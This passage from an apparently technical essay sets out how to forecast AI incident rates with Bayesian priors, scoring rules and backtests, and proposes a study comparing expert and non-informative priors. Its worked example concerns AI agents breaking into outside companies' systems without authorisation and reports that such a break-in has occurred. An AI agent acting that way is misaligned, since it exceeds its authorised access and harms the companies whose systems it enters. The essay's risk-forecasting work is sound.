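The original prior may also be out of date, because the experts had the old model in mind. If the new model can do something that changes how harm could happen, such as working unsupervised for a week, the forecaster should ask the experts for a new prior before release. Otherwise, discounting earlier evidence at each release is enough. The forecaster should not apply a full yearly discount as well, since both allow for the same change. With two releases a year, each halving the weight of earlier evidence, a record keeps only a quarter of its weight after 12 months, compared with the 81% that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated for reactors.

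Old models often stay in use after their successors appear, and an old model's record still counts in full when forecasting its future incidents. The forecaster should therefore track exposure and incidents separately for each generation, make a forecast for each, and add up the forecasts.

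## A worked forecast, and a test of whether the prior helped

Suppose a forecaster has watched five AI developers for two years, or 10 developer-years. The forecaster wants the chance that an AI agent will break into an outside company's systems without authorisation at least once in the next year, and at least once in the next five years. Such a break-in has happened, as Wijk and colleagues describe, but the developers, experts and counts in this example are invented.

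### Three priors and a short record

The forecaster compares three priors. The Jeffreys prior, Gamma(0.5, 0), uses no expert opinion. The other two come from security experts who both expect 0.05 break-ins per developer-year, or one every four years across the five developers. The unsure expert's prior is Gamma(1, 20), and the confident expert's is Gamma(5, 100), which is five times as strong.

The next year adds 5 developer-years of exposure, and the next five years add 25. If the record contains no break-ins, the weak prior becomes Gamma(1, 30), and the predictive formula gives a chance of 1 − 30/35, or 14%, for the next year. The other forecasts follow in the same way:

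| Break-ins so far | Prior | Mean rate after updating | Chance next year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jeffreys | 0.050 | 18% | 47% |
| 0 | Weak | 0.033 | 14% | 45% |
| 0 | Confident | 0.045 | 20% | 64% |
| 1 | Jeffreys | 0.150 | 46% | 85% |
| 1 | Weak | 0.067 | 27% | 70% |
| 1 | Confident | 0.055 | 23% | 71% |

The two experts start with the same expected rate, but after a quiet record their five-year forecasts are 45% and 64%. One reason is that the quiet record lowers the weak prior's mean by a third and the confident prior's by only an eleventh. If each updated mean were the true rate, the five-year chances would be 57% and 68%.

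The rest of the gap arises because a weaker prior leaves more probability on rates near zero, as in the earlier developer-year example. After the quiet record, the chance that the rate is below 0.01 is 26% under the weak prior and 0.5% under the confident prior. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate therefore lowers the weak prior's forecast from 57% to 45%, but the confident prior's only from 68% to 64%. The same effect keeps the Jeffreys forecast below the confident prior's, even though the Jeffreys mean is higher.

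After one break-in, the experts' five-year forecasts become nearly equal, at 70% and 71%. The break-in makes rates near zero implausible, cutting the weak prior's probability of a rate below 0.01 from 26% to 4%. The forecasts now differ more for next year, at 46% with the Jeffreys prior and 27% and 23% with the experts' priors. An insurer who pays for every break-in would expect 0.75 claims next year with the Jeffreys prior and 0.27 with the confident one, so the Jeffreys prior would make the premium nearly three times as high.

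### If the rate doubles every year

These forecasts assume a constant rate. Suppose instead that next year's rate is the same as the past rate, and that it then doubles every year. The next five years would bring as many break-ins as 5 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), or 155, developer-years at today's rate. After a quiet record, the forecasts change as follows, with the constant-rate figure first and the doubling-rate figure second:

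| Horizon | Jeffreys prior | Weak prior | Confident prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18%, 18% | 14%, 14% | 20%, 20% |
| 2 years | 29%, 37% | 25%, 33% | 35%, 47% |
| 3 years | 37%, 53% | 33%, 54% | 47%, 75% |
| 5 years | 47%, 75% | 45%, 84% | 64%, 99% |

Over two years, doubling adds 8 to 12 percentage points to the forecast, about as much as the 10-point gap between the highest and lowest constant-rate forecasts. Over three years, it adds 16 to 28 points, while that gap is 14, so doubling matters more than the choice of prior from the third year. Over longer horizons, slower growth can matter as much as the choice of prior. If the rate grows by 40% a year, the weak prior's five-year forecast rises from 45% to 65%, about as much as it would from switching to the confident prior.

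After one break-in, a doubling rate gives a five-year chance of at least 97% with any of the three priors, so the forecaster should predict the number of break-ins instead. The expected number over the five years is 23 with the Jeffreys prior, 10 with the weak prior and 8 with the confident prior.

The rate may also have been doubling during the two years already observed. In that case the 10 quiet developer-years count as only 3.75 at next year's rate, and the Jeffreys forecast for next year rises from 18% to 35%. If the experts were giving their views on next year's rate, the forecasts based on their priors rise only from 14% to 17% and from 20% to 21%. This is an advantage of asking experts about the period ahead, provided they are roughly right about it.

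### Scoring a probability

To find out which prior gave better forecasts, the forecaster needs a scoring rule. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define the two usual ones. If a forecast gives an event probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then:

- the Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better;
- the logarithmic score is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, and higher is better.

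A 20% forecast of a break-in during the year gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a logarithmic score of −0.22 if no break-in occurs. If one does, the forecast gets 0.64 and −1.61.

Both scores are proper, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Some scores for rare events lack this property. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examined a betting-based score that seismologists had used to rank forecasts. In one simulated comparison, a third of the time the score favoured a forecast that was three times too low, and it almost never favoured the exactly correct one.

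The Brier score depends on absolute errors and the logarithmic score on ratios. If the true yearly chance is 5%, forecasts of 0% and 10% have the same expected Brier score, but the logarithmic score penalises the 0% forecast infinitely if the event happens. For severe incidents, a forecast of "never" is usually a much worse mistake than doubling the risk, so the logarithmic score should be the main measure. With this score, though, a single event that a forecaster thought nearly impossible can outweigh years of good forecasts.

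The Brier score also gives little credit for skill at rare events when a test includes common ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on the other questions gets an average score of about 0.125. One who is moderately good at the even-odds questions but has no skill at the rare events gets about 0.1, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

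A forecaster can score well on either rule and still get the level of risk badly wrong. Nane and Cooke compare two imaginary weather forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a 45% chance of rain, it rains on 1% of days, and at 55% it rains on 99%. The second forecaster still gets clearly better Brier and logarithmic scores, because those forecasts separate wet days from dry ones so well. A test of priors should therefore also compare the expected number of incidents with the actual number.

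### How many observations it takes

In the worked example, scoring the forecasts will reveal little for years about which prior is better. After the quiet record, the weak prior gives another quiet year a probability of 86%, and the confident prior gives it 80%. A quiet year would therefore favour the weak prior by odds of only 1.07 to 1, and a break-in would favour the confident one by 1.4 to 1. A single five-year forecast would not be much more informative. Someone who began undecided between the two priors would end up at most about 60% sure which was better.

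The logarithmic score makes it possible to calculate how much evidence a test needs. Suppose the true yearly chance of an event is 5%, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 2%. A year with an event adds ln(0.05/0.02), or 0.916, to the first forecaster's lead. A quiet year reduces the lead by 0.031, because the second forecaster gave it a slightly higher probability. The average gain per year is

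0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031 = 0.016

A lead in total score can be read as odds, since the forecaster with the higher total gave a higher probability to the outcomes as a whole. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a lead of ln(20), or 3.0. At an expected lead of 0.0163 per observation, reaching 3.0 takes about 184 independent yearly observations. Because results vary by chance, there is only a 44% chance that the odds have reached 20 to 1 by then, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 400 observations.

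What limits the test is the number of events. In 184 observations there would be about nine. For the five developers in the example, with a true rate of 0.05 break-ins per developer-year, the average requirements for odds of 20 to 1 are:

| Error in the worse forecast | Break-ins expected by then | Years of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ten times too low | 2.1 | 9 |
| Rate 2.5 times too low | 9.5 | 38 |
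| Rate 2.5 times too high | 5.1 | 21 |
| Rate ten times too high | 0.4 | 2 |

A few years without an incident are strong evidence against a forecast that is far too high, so the error shows quickly. Underestimates take longer to detect, which is a problem when they are the more dangerous mistake.

Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a similar result for forecasts of extreme outcomes, such as the largest loss a bank should expect on most days. The effective sample size is the number of times the outcome went beyond a forecast, however many ordinary days the record contains. Serafini and colleagues simulated 10,000 places where an earthquake might occur, each with a true chance of 0.1%, and compared a correct forecast with one three times too low. The test was inconclusive 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% with the logarithmic score, because there were only about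 ten earthquakes.

Lower forecasts also tend to score better at first. If the true yearly chance of an incident is 5%, there is a 49% chance of 14 years in a row without one, and the 2% forecast would score better in every one of those years. Coelho shows that when extreme outcomes are scarce, the less cautious forecaster tends to come out significantly better on the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard significance test, regardless of which forecaster is actually better. Anyone who scores AI forecasts after a few years without an incident could likewise wrongly conclude that the experts were alarmists.

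### Pooling, backtesting and near misses

Scoring forecasts for many types of incident together can shorten the test from 180 years to a practical length. With 60 types, each with a 5% yearly chance, collecting 184 observations would take about three years if the types were independent.

But the types are not independent, because one new model or one change in how companies use agents can affect them all. If outcomes in the same year have a correlation of 0.05, 60 types provide only as much information as about 15 independent ones (60/(1 + 59 × 0.05)). The test then takes 12 years. Adding more types hardly helps, because however many there are, they can't provide more information than 20 independent ones a year.

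Ignoring the correlation can also make good forecasts look bad. Blöchlinger, in *Validation of Default Probabilities*, illustrates this with loans whose default rate doubles in the worst economic conditions. A forecaster who correctly puts the long-run default rate at 3% expects 30 defaults among 1,000 loans, but in such a year there would be about 60. A test that assumes defaults are independent would treat this as a miss of more than five standard deviations and reject the forecast. Blöchlinger argues that a good forecaster's errors can be correlated within a period but not between periods, because each new forecast takes the last surprise into account. A pooled test should therefore treat each year, not each incident type, as the independent unit.

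Pooling also makes it tempting to rely on common incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses three statistical models to project deepfake incidents over 12 months, which give 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month. A few months of data would probably show whether the lowest or the highest projection was further off, but we would learn little from it about whether anyone can forecast break-ins by AI agents.

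Backtesting gives results immediately. The forecaster hides part of the past record, asks experts for a prior based only on earlier evidence, and scores the resulting forecasts on the hidden part. But the experts may already know the hidden outcomes. Few security specialists, for example, could set aside the Hugging Face incident when giving a prior for agent break-ins. This biases the comparison in favor of the expert prior, because hindsight can improve that prior but has no effect on the Jeffreys prior.

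The choice of questions can leak outcomes too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows the backtest takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, someone who designs a backtest today might include agent break-ins only because they happened. The list of incident types should come from a document written before the hidden period, such as an old risk register.

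Stated training cutoffs are unreliable, so a language model with an early cutoff may not work as an expert who has not seen the data. Paleka and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o knew about an event after its stated cutoff. The usual check for such leakage is whether a model does better on questions resolved before its cutoff than after it, but a better score on the earlier questions does not prove leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Models legitimately know more about events close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

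Even slight leakage can ruin a comparison. In Zhang and Stadie's model, leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from what it would otherwise have been to the true outcome. This multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)², so moving halfway cuts the score by 75%. They recommend comparing the forecasting model with a similar one whose training ended before the period under test. For human experts, archived forecasts work better, because someone who wrote down a probability in 2022 could not have known what happened in 2025.

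The remaining option is to score forecasts of near misses. If near misses are ten times as common as break-ins, the five developers together would have about 2.5 a year. If a forecast of the near-miss rate was 2.5 times too low, the forecaster could then detect the error in about four years, instead of the 38 needed for break-ins.

However, this tests only half of the forecast. An expert could predict near misses perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of five about how often one escalates into a break-in. Near misses are also poorly documented, as Jackson and colleagues note, and public collections classify them inconsistently. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident includes "near harm" events, whereas the OECD's monitor has a separate category for hazards. A forecaster who took near misses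 from one source and incidents from the other would count some events twice.

### A study comparing expert and non-informative priors

A direct comparison of expert and non-informative priors on AI incidents would be new. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as a young field that mostly studies causes and general patterns, although other safety-critical industries routinely forecast incidents. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) found no standard benchmark for experts' priors in any field, but it offers a usable definition of a useful prior as one that leads to better predictions than a reference prior.

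The closest precedent for AI compares expert judgments with incident records but does not test forecasts. OWASP, a software-security organisation, publishes a ranking of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared votes from about 29 practitioners with 6,639 incidents. Agreement beyond chance was weak, at about 0.20, and the 90% interval included zero. The practitioners voted on importance rather than frequency, so the weak agreement does not show that they were wrong. Their ranking also cannot be used to test whether they would have predicted the right number of incidents.

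A better study could run as follows:

1. An independent panel chooses 60 incident types, from common fraud to agent break-ins, and writes a definition and a unit of exposure for each.
2. Experts read an evidence file with a fixed closing date and give a prior for every type.
3. The researchers record incidents for one year without scoring any forecasts. The Jeffreys prior needs this start, because without any exposure its formula makes an incident certain.
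4. At the end of that year, and every year afterwards, they update all the priors on the same data and publish forecasts of the number of incidents.
5. Judges who have not seen the forecasts decide which reported events count.

The study should compare at least four priors: the Jeffreys prior, the uniform prior, the experts' prior, and a version of the experts' prior with the same mean but a quarter of the strength. Comparing the last two would show whether the experts were too confident. The study needs two uninformative priors because the result can depend on the baseline. *AutoElicit* (2024), which tested priors written by language models, found that a different uninformative prior gave better predictions than the original one on some medical tasks, although the language models' priors remained more informative. All the forecasts should use the same assumption about growth, since a difference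 in growth could easily affect the results more than a difference between priors.

The main outcome would be the average difference in logarithmic score between the experts' prior and the Jeffreys prior, per incident type and year. The researchers should calculate it from the probability each prior gave to the actual number of incidents, because scoring only whether any occurred would treat one fraud the same as 50. They should also report the Brier score and the ratio of expected to actual incidents. Some readers may find these scores hard to interpret, so the study could also estimate how many extra developer-years of data the Jeffreys prior would need to match the experts. Selby and colleagues made a similar comparison when they asked how many weather records a statistical model would need to match a language model's guess.

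Accurate judging matters more for rare events than for common ones. If judges misclassify 2% of outcomes, an event with a true yearly chance of 2% will appear to happen 3.9% of the time. The study would then reward forecasts nearly double the true chance. Automatic classification would probably be worse. When Lambros and Wilson had people check the labels that three language models had given to incidents, the share of correct labels ranged from 93% for some categories to 13% for another. Human judges should therefore review every apparent incident of the rarer types and a sample of the cases the software rejected.

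The main horizon should be one year, because it provides new results every year. The study should also score three-year and five-year forecasts, where growth and the prior's strength matter more. But three-year forecasts made in successive years share most of their outcomes, so they are not separate tests. A study that ends after three scored years would have only one complete set of three-year results and no five-year results.

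Researchers will want to look at the results before the study ends, but ordinary significance tests become unreliable if someone keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides confidence intervals for the difference in score between two forecasters that remain valid whenever the study stops. Its main method needs a score with fixed limits, so the Brier score would suit these interim checks.

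The researchers should report results separately for incident types with no recorded events, one or two, and ten or more. Expert priors should help most in the first group and hardly at all in the last. If the forecasts that used expert priors were more accurate by the same margin in all three groups, the researchers should suspect that the experts knew some of the outcomes, or that the forecasts being compared differed in something other than the prior.

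Serafini and colleagues recommend checking before a test starts whether it could tell the forecasts apart. If each incident type has a 5% yearly chance and the correlation between types is 0.05, three scored years would usually be too few to distinguish a correct forecast of 5% from one of 2%. They would be about enough to distinguish it from one of 0.5%, which takes around 42 independent observations. A short study could show that experts are wrong by a factor of ten, but it would need a decade or more to show that they are right to within a factor of two or three.
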